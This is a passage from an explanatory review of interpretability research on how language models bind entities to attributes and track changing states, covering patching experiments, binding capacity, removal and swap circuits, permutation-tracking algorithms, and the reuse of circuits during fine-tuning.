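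A sharp lexical signal can help a blurry positional one pick out the right group. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the positional term gives group 10 a score of 2.0 and groups 9 and 11 a score of 1.8 each. If we ignore the other groups, a softmax over these scores gives group 10 a probability of only 38%. If the lexical term adds 3 to group 10's score, its probability rises to 92%.

To fit and test the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices in a list of twenty. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and 15% for testing. The table compares the formula's probabilities with those of Gemma 2 2B on the music task. A score of 1 means the two are identical.

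| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, all on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

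Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the full formula, which scores 0.95 on average, and a model that puts all its probability on the group indicated by order, which scores 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability. But this gap overstates how much the lexical and reflexive mechanisms contribute, because a position-only model does much better when its signal can blur, scoring 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task in Qwen2.5 7B.

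The scores also describe patched runs in which the three signals conflict. When the researchers made order agree with one of the other two signals, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose the group that both signals pointed to. The formula leaves out some interactions between the signals. For example, the lexical signal has more effect when it points near the group that order picks out, and less when it points near the group that the reflexive signal picks out.

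To get closer to natural text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. In the boxes task, Gemma 2 2B's mix of mechanisms changed little even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied more on order, though the order signal also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no order information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this could explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long documents. Varying the wording of each clause made no difference, but the test texts were still padded lists, very unlike natural prose.

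### The mix depends on the architecture

All nine of these models apply rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models are hybrids, which change or drop these embeddings in some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models from eight families. Of the three mechanisms, the positional one accounted for the largest share of classified answers in all thirteen standard models but in none of the nine hybrids. Its share was 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

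These models differ in many ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that another group had trained with the same settings. In the standard one, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers was 0.30. Limiting half the layers to a short window of nearby tokens raised it to 0.40. Removing the position embeddings from the other layers as well lowered it to 0.14. In this last model, a linear probe was worse at recovering a box's place in the list (82.7% against 94.8%) but recovered the object in the box just as well. The hybrid design therefore seems to weaken the ordering IDs, and the model relies on identity instead.

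Relying on identity makes retrieval less accurate when several candidates look alike. The researchers hid four keys, each made of four words, in a long text and asked for the value of one of them. The standard model scored 97.0% and the hybrid 88.2% when the keys had no words in common. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. But when the task was to return several values for the same key, the hybrid scored 80.8% and the standard model 35.0%.

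Enouen and Galhotra point out that Prakash and colleagues also studied only standard models. Order-based retrieval in those belief stories may therefore be less prominent in hybrid models, even if the same mechanisms are present.

### Splitting an attention score

Patching the whole vector at the last token shows what the vector contains, but not how an attention head uses it. The head's score for an earlier token is a single number, so the score alone doesn't show whether the query and key matched on order, identity or something else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* introduces a method for identifying which features matched.

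The method multiplies every entry of the query q by every entry of the key k, which gives a grid of products. It then compares the average grid under two conditions:

ΔC = (average of q·kᵀ when the feature matches) − (average of q·kᵀ when it doesn't)

Suppose the query and the key each have two entries, the first for order and the second for identity, and every entry is +1 or −1. If order matches and identity is random, the grid of their products averages 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. If order doesn't match, the corner averages −1. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves 2 in the corner and 0 elsewhere, so only order remains. In a real head, each feature is spread over many entries, and singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest directions, recovers each feature's subspace.

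The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, with lists of nine objects in nine boxes. For order, they compared the box at the queried object's place in the list with boxes at other places. For identity, they compared a box that holds the jam with the same box in a copy of the text where it holds a pen. The box's place in the list is the same in both texts, so only the object's identity changes.

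Order usually took up two or three dimensions in each head, and identity nine or ten. The researchers then swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and a wrong one. Swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing.

These results support Feng and Steinhardt's guess that attention heads do the matching, and they show that one head can match on order and identity at once. The method also divides each token's score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. In one example, identity contributed more than order, and parts of the score went to the wrong boxes, which the total score would not have shown. The remainder shows that the account is incomplete. The method finds only features that researchers define in advance, and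 the researchers did not try to isolate the reflexive pointer.

### How many pairs a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall declines as the number of pairs grows. Each text lists K entities with a one-word task for each, and the model has to name one entity's task. They define capacity, K₅₀, as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its single-pair level to the chance level of 4%.

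In eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

so doubling a model's size would multiply its capacity by about 1.8. The fit is fairly loose (R² = 0.73), and the models come from only four families.

Size seems less decisive in a coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's capacity stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5's capacity rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to 10 at 1.5 billion and at least 24 (the test's maximum) at 3 billion, but was only 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for later ones. Ravulapalli and Chadha can't tell which part of the recipe matters, because the models also differ in data, architecture and many other ways. I wouldn't rely heavily on any single figure,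 because OPT-1.3B has a capacity of 10 pairs in one test and 38 in the other.

Unrelated filler between the list and the question also lowers recall. With eight pairs in the list, recall across eight models ranged from 27% to 96% without filler and from 10% to 31% after 256 tokens of it. Capacity falls by about half if the baseline is recall of a single pair without filler, but hardly changes if the baseline is recall of a single pair with filler. Much of the damage may therefore come from filler making any pair harder to retrieve, however many the list contains.

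Ravulapalli and Chadha then looked at individual errors. The pair's place in the list helped to predict whether the model would make a mistake, with the fewest mistakes on early pairs. The overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to this prediction. Neither factor predicted which wrong answer the model would give. The model gave the most similar entity's task in 12% to 19% of errors, below the 20% expected by chance, and gave tasks from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance.

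This result isn't directly comparable to the near misses that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, although the two seem to conflict. Those near misses came from patches that made the signals disagree, while the errors here occurred naturally after 256 tokens of filler.

Ravulapalli and Chadha don't claim to know why recall fails. They point out that recall curves can't separate two possible causes: the model may have lost the pair, or it may still hold the pair and fail to reach it. If s is the probability that it keeps the pair, a the probability that it can then reach it, and b the chance level, recall is

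p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

With b at 4%, a recall of 52% means s · a = 0.5. The model might keep half the pairs and reach all of those, or keep every pair and reach only half. Interventions on the activations could distinguish the two, but Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't run any.

Interference can also come from a text's own earlier statements. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on texts that repeatedly overwrite the values of the same keys. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the amount of interference, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The decline showed no sign of levelling off in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

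## How a model follows boxes whose contents change

When a text overwrites a value, as in Wang and Sun's tests, the latest statement contains the whole answer. Many other changes in a story leave the answer spread across several sentences. If someone adds a watch to a box that already holds a peach, no single sentence lists everything in the box.

In 2023, Kim and Schuster built a test in which the contents of seven boxes change. Suppose Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, and Box 2 a clock and a jar. The text then gives instructions to put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains the". The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple, which come from three different sentences. For Box 2, the model has to leave out the jar, even though the text initially places it there.

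The scores from 2023 are out of date. Pretrained models of the time could do the task to a limited extent, and a 2024 follow-up found that training on code helped. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two somewhat newer models. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B listed the exact contents 91.3% of the time after one change to the box in question and 57.3% of the time after seven. For CodeLlama-13B, the figures were 16.1% and 6.9%.

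*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that most people would also struggle to track the boxes without pen and paper, and that models do far better on natural stories than the older results suggested.

For current models, the closest test uses variables instead of boxes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well when each update gave a variable a new value. When updates added to a variable's old value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance once problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The best models can therefore follow many changes, but some kinds are much harder than others.

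### No running record

A model could follow the boxes by keeping a record of all seven and updating it after each sentence. If it did, its activations at the end of the text should encode the contents of every box, whichever one the question is about.

Tang and colleagues looked for such a picture with linear probes, mostly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained the probes on the vector at the last token, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the":

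- One set had to locate each of 100 possible objects in one of the seven boxes or in none. For objects that the text mentions, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, where guessing gives about 12%.
- Another set only had to tell whether each object was in the box that the question asks about. Accuracy was close to 90%, against 50% for guessing.
- A third set had to tell which objects the text had mentioned at all, and did so accurately. The vector therefore contains the other objects, but doesn't sort them by box.

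The 90% accuracy overstates how well the probes did, because most of the mentioned objects are in some other box and a probe can score well by answering "no". The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were correct. Probes trained on the box number in each instruction, which had to recover what that box held at that point in the text, did much worse. They found 29% of the objects, and 13% of the objects they reported were correct.

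Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant sentences in parallel at the last token. Probes for a box's old and final contents did best in about the same layers, however many times its contents had changed. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. If a model instead waited for the question and then replayed the changes in order, one layer after another, the old contents should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

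A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in another form, so these failures don't prove that there is no running record. How the models carry out each kind of instruction supports that conclusion more strongly.

### Putting things in

Tang and colleagues first traced how CodeLlama-13B handles an added object. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. Four groups of attention heads do most of the work:

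1. At the box number in the "put" sentence, heads in early layers read the sentence and record where the object comes in the order.
2. At the box number in the question, heads find the earlier mention of that number and copy this order information forward.
3. At the last token, heads in the middle layers pick it up.
4. Later heads at the last token use it to find the object, and raise the probability of that word.

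This is again retrieval by ordering ID. The circuit for objects that were in the box from the start has the same four stages. The two circuits share many heads in the last two stages but few in the first two. Even so, the first-stage heads of one circuit can largely replace those of the other, and both circuits send the order information through the same subspace.

The model therefore treats "put the watch into Box 1" as one more binding, and it fails mostly at collecting all the bindings at the end. In a test with a single added object, CodeLlama-13B named a correct object first 91% of the time but gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It often listed the original objects or the new one, but rarely both.

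### Taking things out

Removal is harder to study because the correct behaviour is to leave a word out. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a "remove" sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, apparently because it made clear that the answer should be an object. The removed object gained less than the others and so fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, it also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a different box from the one in the "remove" sentence. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested showed a similar pattern.

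To find the source of this effect, the researchers trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as "never there", "there" or "removed". The probes succeeded both at the object's name and at the box number in the "remove" sentence. To test which of these the model uses, the researchers deleted from the vector whatever the probes were reading. (If a probe reads only the first entry of a two-entry vector, this turns (3, 2) into (0, 2).) Deleting the information at the object's name in an early layer brought the object back into the answer, while deleting it at the box number had no effect.

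So the model marks the jar as "removed" rather than "removed from Box 2", which Tang and colleagues call global removal. This shortcut causes no errors in the original boxes task, because no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object.

Now suppose that Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. The text says to remove the pill from Box 0, and then asks about Box 3. With made-up scores, and a model that lists every object scoring above 3, the two kinds of mark give different answers:

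| Object | Score from Box 3's bindings | With the mark "removed from Box 0" | With the mark "removed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pill | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Hat, in another box | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A mark tied to Box 0 leaves the correct answer, "the jar and the pill", unchanged. The global mark also suppresses the pill in Box 3, so the model wrongly answers "the jar".

Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for this case and 300 for each of two others where global removal should cause mistakes. They tried to repair the mistakes by deleting the mark at the object's name. The table shows how often the object was wrongly missing, and how many of those mistakes the deletion fixed at the layer where it worked best.

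| Test | CodeLlama-13B: missing | Fixed | Llama-3.1-70B: missing | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the most convincing, because the hat prompts contain an impossible instruction. A sensible reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong, in which case the hat really is gone. In the third test, the prediction held for CodeLlama-13B but failed for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never lost the object. The larger model must have some way of letting a later "put" override an earlier "remove". Its 50% repair rate means little, since it made mistakes on only 1% of 300 prompts, which is just a few.

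Deleting the mark helps CodeLlama-13B least in the third test. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the model also has to work out which instruction came last, and editing the mark can't provide that information.

Moving an object combines the two operations. "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" puts a removal mark on the apple and binds it to Box 1. Presumably the new binding outweighs the mark when the question is about Box 1, since a global mark would otherwise suppress the apple there too.

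How the mark lowers the object's score at the end remains unknown. The researchers tested whether the mark is passed along as order information, as a binding is, by patching in a "remove" sentence that should have suppressed the object at a different place in the list. The answer changed as predicted in only about 15% of cases.

### Swapping two boxes

A "remove" sentence names the object it affects, which gives the model something to mark, but "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only boxes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies this case in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In its example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the model is asked what Box R contains after the swap.

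Let the three pairs have the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. A model could rewrite its record as soon as it reads the swap, so that Box R is now bound to the sock. Or it could leave the record alone and change what it looks up. If the swap involves pairs i and j, the second method replaces the binding ID k in the question with

ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

The question about Box R starts with binding ID 0, the swap changes it to 1, and the model fetches the object with that ID, the sock. Oh and Demberg call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

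The patching experiments suggest that the model does not rewrite its record of the boxes after a swap. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, whereas information about the boxes travelled through the swap sentence. If the model had rewritten its record, information about the sock should have passed through an updated vector for Box R. Patching the full stop after the swap, where a rewritten record ought to be available, had some effect on questions about one box. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and it did so for all three boxes.

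The circuit in Gemma 2 9B consists of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads and reaches 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Some of these heads pass on the position of the other box in the swap, and others use it to update the position that the question refers to. At the colon, one group of heads reads the updated position and another uses it to find and copy the object.

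To check that the group reading the position handles addresses and not objects, Oh and Demberg replaced only its attention pattern, which determines which tokens the heads attend to. The new pattern came from a prompt whose answer was in a different position. In the original text, that position held the rabbit, and the rabbit's score rose by 6.79. In a control, the other prompt had new objects but the same positions, and the score of its answer, an egg, rose by only 0.26.

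They then tested whether these heads match binding IDs by shifting their queries, their keys or both towards a different ID. The results for Gemma 2 9B fit this idea fairly well. Shifting the queries changed which pair the heads attended to most in 47% of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31%. Shifting both should cancel out, and the rate fell to 12%, not far above the 6% for a random shift. The other models fit less well. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the queries changed the most-attended pair less often than a random shift did, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two shifts did not cancel. The evidence that these models wait for the question is therefore stronger than the evidence that they all do the matching in the same way.

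Oh and Demberg see their results as consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, and this seems right. In both studies the original bindings stay in place, and the model applies the changes when it answers. A change leaves a mark on an object in one study and a redirection between boxes in the other, but the models also had to read different sentences.

A series of swaps might be hard for both accounts to explain. If R swaps with S and then S swaps with T, the model has to follow the redirections in order, which it can't do just by pooling the relevant sentences. Oh and Demberg added more boxes and an irrelevant swap, but left multiple swaps to future work.

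### Long chains of rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied long chains directly, though in models trained for the purpose. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations, which are instructions for rearranging three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to output the resulting arrangement.

Take three objects in the order ABC. We can write a permutation as three digits that give the new places of whatever is now first, second and third. So 213 sends the first object to place 2 and the second to place 1, and leaves the third alone. Here are four permutations, applied one at a time:

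| Permutation | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| 213 | BAC |
| 132 | BCA |
| 312 | CAB |
| 321 | BAC |

This takes four steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. The associative algorithm is faster because it combines neighbouring permutations before it knows what they will apply to:

1. Combine 213 and 132. The first object goes to place 2 and then to place 3, the second goes to place 1 and stays there, and the third stays in place 3 and then goes to place 2. The result is 312.
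2. At the same time, combine 312 and 321 in the same way. The result is 132.
3. Combine these two results, 312 and 132. This gives 213, which turns ABC into BAC, as before.

Steps 1 and 2 can happen in the same layer, so four permutations need only two layers. Each further layer doubles the number of permutations that the model can combine, so seven layers are enough for 100. If a_t is the permutation at token t (counting from 0), the vector at that token after layer l should hold the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations:

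h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where the dot means "followed by". In the example, h(3, 2) combines h(1, 1), the result of step 1, with h(3, 1), the result of step 2. The result of step 2 isn't an arrangement of the objects at any point in the sequence. It describes a change that could apply to any arrangement.

Some of the trained models instead learned a variant called the parity-associative algorithm, which begins with a shortcut. A permutation's parity is whether it is equivalent to an odd or an even number of two-object swaps. In the example, the permutations 213, 132 and 321 are odd and 312 is even. Three odd permutations make the total odd, so the result must be 213, 132 or 321. The odd permutations can be counted in any order, so the model can do this in a few early layers. It then uses a version of the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining possibilities.

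Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the algorithms mainly by patching. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer, and then restored the original vectors for the first few tokens at one layer to see how many they needed to restore to get the original answer back. If the model worked through the permutations one by one, this number would grow by a fixed amount with each layer. In the associative algorithm, it doubles with each layer because the effect of the first permutation has spread twice as far. Some models showed this doubling. Others also had a region where restoring the tokens only partly recovered the answer, and the remaining mistakes had the wrong parity. We would expect this if parity had already reached the end of the sequence by a separate route.

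Other tests separated the models into the same two groups:

- Probes could read the parity of the final arrangement from fairly early layers in the parity-associative models. In the associative models, they could read it only at the last layer or not at all.
- On sequences longer than those in training, the parity-associative models continued to get the parity right after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong. In the associative models both failed at the same length, which was usually longer.
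- Only the parity-associative models had attention heads that picked out the odd permutations.

No model showed signs of working step by step. The order of the training examples alone could change which algorithm a model learned. The researchers could also lead a model to the parity-associative algorithm by training it to predict parity first.

Li, Guo and Andreas's models compute the state at every token, while Tang and colleagues' models apparently don't. Tang and colleagues think this is because the boxes task names each affected object, so a model can often answer without working out the intermediate states. The training probably matters too. Li, Guo and Andreas penalised their models for every wrong intermediate arrangement, whereas a model trained on ordinary text rarely has to predict the contents of seven boxes after every sentence. They leave open whether models use either algorithm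 for situations described in natural language.

### Running out of layers

Even the associative algorithm needs another layer each time the sequence doubles in length, so any model with a fixed number of layers will have too few once the sequence is long enough. A cleverer algorithm can avoid this limit for three objects but almost certainly not for five, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*.

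Their argument uses two classes of problems from complexity theory, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. A single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in this class. NC¹ contains problems that may need a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is among the hardest of them. If the two classes differ, no transformer can correctly track ball 5 through every sequence of swaps, of any length, in a single pass. Most experts believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

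This limit doesn't explain the failures on short problems, such as Llama-3.1-70B's drop to 57%. Seven changes to a box would take only three rounds of pairing, and the model has far more layers than that. One possible cause of the drop is the way the model pools the relevant sentences.

The limit also depends on the kind of change. If each update directly gives a variable a new value, the model only has to find the latest value. In a swap, the new value depends on the state just before it, which may depend on an earlier swap. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that small transformers trained on such problems did not fully learn those with swaps, even at the lengths used in training. Networks with recurrent layers, which carry a state from one token to the next, learned them.

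Writing out the reasoning lets a transformer get around the limit. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, and all the layers then run again to produce the next token. In the example with ABC, the model could write BAC, BCA, CAB and BAC in turn, making only one change each time. The number of sequential steps can then grow with the length of the written reasoning. The information at the box numbers also fades as the instructions pile up, and Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps with this by breaking a long text into short stretches.

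Reasoning before answering helps some models much more than others. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a "tracking capacity" of 4 when it answered immediately and 300 when it reasoned first, although the interval for the second figure runs from 8 to 950. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 97 to 300, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 46.

### Tracking without a current state

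The experiments on boxes suggest that language models mostly work out a box's contents when asked, using the changes described earlier, rather than updating the contents after each change. A shop could similarly track its stock by keeping the receipts and adding them up when someone asks, instead of updating a count after every sale. Both methods can give the right answer, but only updating after each change produces a running count.

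The models still track entities in the sense that they can often answer correctly after a box's contents change. But a model may not represent Box 1 as holding the peach, the watch and the apple at any point before the question. A researcher who probed it for the box's contents halfway through the story might find very little, even if the model would have answered correctly when asked.

This needn't be true of every transformer. The permutation models do compute a current state, and in the 2021 experiments with beakers, T5's vectors contained some information about the final contents before anyone asked about them. Models fine-tuned for the boxes task may also be exceptions. Most of the evidence for receipts comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

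If models work this way, then when asked about Sally, they could infer where she thinks the marble is by leaving out whatever happened while she was away. They may not need to store a separate record of her outdated belief.

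## How training builds the circuit and fine-tuning reuses it

The circuits that bind objects to boxes form during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Most models are then fine-tuned, which means they are trained for a shorter time on something narrower, such as conversations or arithmetic. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, a model could get better at questions about beliefs without forming new circuits for them.

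In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied why training Llama-7B on arithmetic made it much better at naming the object in a box, even though arithmetic problems don't mention boxes. (Prakash also led the later work on Bob and Carla.) The researchers wanted to know whether the model had gained a new circuit or the old one had improved.

### One circuit in four models

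The prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". The list names the object first and the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't find the answer by matching an earlier copy of the same phrase. The contents never change, so the task tests only binding. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

The researchers searched Llama-7B for the circuit with path patching, working backwards from the answer. They took the replacement activations from prompts whose objects, labels and question were random, and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer:

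score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, gives −0.75. They first looked for heads that affect the answer directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1%, they had 72, in four groups:

1. Structure readers (5 heads) work at the earlier mention of the box and attend mainly to words in the same clause.
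2. Position detectors (20 heads) work at the box's name in the question, and pick up where the right object comes in the list.
3. Position transmitters (7 heads) bring that position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers (40 heads), also at the last token, use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

The stages that Tang and colleagues later traced in CodeLlama-13B follow much the same plan.

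To work out what each group does, the researchers patched heads between prompts chosen so that each kind of information would lead to a different answer. Suppose the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. A second prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. The answer to the original becomes "computer" if the patched heads carry the object itself, or "cross" if they carry its place in the list. To test for the box's name, the second prompt asks about Box Y instead, which should produce "pot". The method, desiderata-based component masking, uses gradient descent to choose which heads to patch together.

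All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried its position. The structure readers responded to none of the tests, so their name describes only where they attend. The position seems to be a count of boxes or statements, much like an ordering ID. Patching the transmitters produced the predicted answer in 34% to 38% of cases when one prompt contained filler words, but in only 20% when it mentioned extra boxes before the right pair. These rates are all low, and Prakash and colleagues call their description of the position incomplete.

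They then tested the same 72-head circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
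| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0.01 or less, so the old circuit still works in all three models. In the two arithmetic models, it scores higher than the full original Llama-7B.

But the faithfulness scores make the reuse look more complete than it is. If arithmetic training had not changed the accuracy of the 72 heads, their faithfulness in Goat-7B would still have been 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80. Accuracy rose by 0.16 in the whole model but by only 0.07 in the old circuit, so more than half of the gain depends on other heads.

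When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each, including 54 of the original 72. They conclude that fine-tuning adds components, but the difference in size partly reflects their own choices. Path patching gives no natural cut-off, and they began with 200 heads for each arithmetic model and only 90 for Llama-7B.

Another of their results suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. The original Llama-7B has an accuracy of 0.66, which rises to 0.77 when it runs only the 175 heads in Goat-7B's circuit. Both figures use Llama-7B's own weights, without arithmetic fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that some heads outside the circuit push the model away from the right answer. If so, much of fine-tuning's effect may have come from making better use of heads that Llama-7B already had.

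### Patching from one model into another

Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, moves activations between two models that process the same prompt, instead of between two prompts in one model:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, and overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
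3. Let the rest of Llama-7B finish and record its answer.
4. Repeat this for many prompts, and compare the accuracy with the 0.66 that Llama-7B reaches unaided and the 0.82 of Goat-7B.
5. Do the same for the other groups, and for FLoat-7B.

Patching activations from the fine-tuned models' position transmitters into Llama-7B raised its accuracy substantially. Patching in activations from their value fetchers raised it to the level of the fine-tuned models. Llama-7B can therefore use the fine-tuned models' activations, which it couldn't do if fine-tuning had moved the information to unrelated directions in the residual stream.

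The researchers attribute the improvement to better positional information and a stronger representation of the fetched object. The evidence for the first is fairly direct, because Llama-7B's own fetchers do better when given positions from Goat-7B.

The evidence that fine-tuning improved the fetchers themselves is weaker. They come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any earlier improvements in Goat-7B. If fine-tuning had improved only the positions, and the fetchers then found the right object 82% of the time instead of 66%, copying their outputs into Llama-7B would still transfer the whole improvement. To isolate the fetchers, researchers would need to run Goat-7B's fetchers on Llama-7B's positions.

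### Watching a small network learn to bind

Fine-tuning starts with a circuit that pretraining has already built. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how such a circuit forms in a small transformer trained from scratch, with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. The training data consists of short programs that assign values to variables. For example, a program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the network has to give the value of w. To do this, it must follow the chain from w to j to k to 2 and ignore other chains that branch off or lead elsewhere. Each program has 16 assignments, and the chains have up to four steps.

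For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network began to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut works well because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later, the network learned to follow chains wherever they start, and accuracy eventually passed 99.9%. Five more runs with other random seeds went through similar phases.

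Wu and colleagues traced the trained network's mechanism by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching vectors from the changed program into the network's run on the original. In most programs, the number moves along the chain from line to line, mainly in layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 bring it to the final token. One head helps with both the second and third steps.

When the answer is on the first line, however, the network usually moves the number straight to the end of the program after the first layers, as in the early shortcut. The network kept the shortcut and learned the general mechanism on top of it, and the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary.

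Testing on programs of unfamiliar lengths reveals this division of labour, which near-perfect accuracy had hidden. Accuracy stays high for programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer is on a line after the first, but drops sharply below 14 lines and above 17 when the answer is on the first line.

Some of the mechanism remains unexplained. In four-step chains, patching can trace the number only partway. The network can also follow chains of up to 13 steps, more than 12 layers could handle at one step per layer. It doesn't seem to keep a list of every variable's current value. Linear probes recovered the complete list only 8.9% of the time, and Tang and colleagues' probes similarly failed to find a running record of the boxes.

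### What the training data has to contain

The label-swapping experiments of Li and Webb suggest when a network will learn only a shortcut. Most of them use an even simpler task, in which the network is given three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and has to complete the same pattern. After "car pen car", "hat cup" should continue with "hat". The researchers averaged the network's activations over many examples of each pattern, swapped one average for the other, and counted how often the answer flipped to fit the other pattern. A high flip rate means that the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens.

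Variety in the data made the difference:

- The flip rate was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more.
- It was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500.
- With the vocabulary still at 100, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

Some networks with low flip rates still answered new examples correctly. When each token had always been an A or always a B in training, a network with a small vocabulary could get nearly everything right by learning which token plays which role, but it failed when the researchers reversed the roles. With a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer network also reached 95% accuracy at a flip rate of 0%, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A model's answers can therefore look the same before and after it acquires the abstract mechanism.

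In their binding task, Li and Webb swapped the average label vectors at the queried entity. They estimated these vectors from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the vectors couldn't depend on particular tokens. The swap always flipped the answer when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but did so only 44% of the time when each token was restricted to one role.

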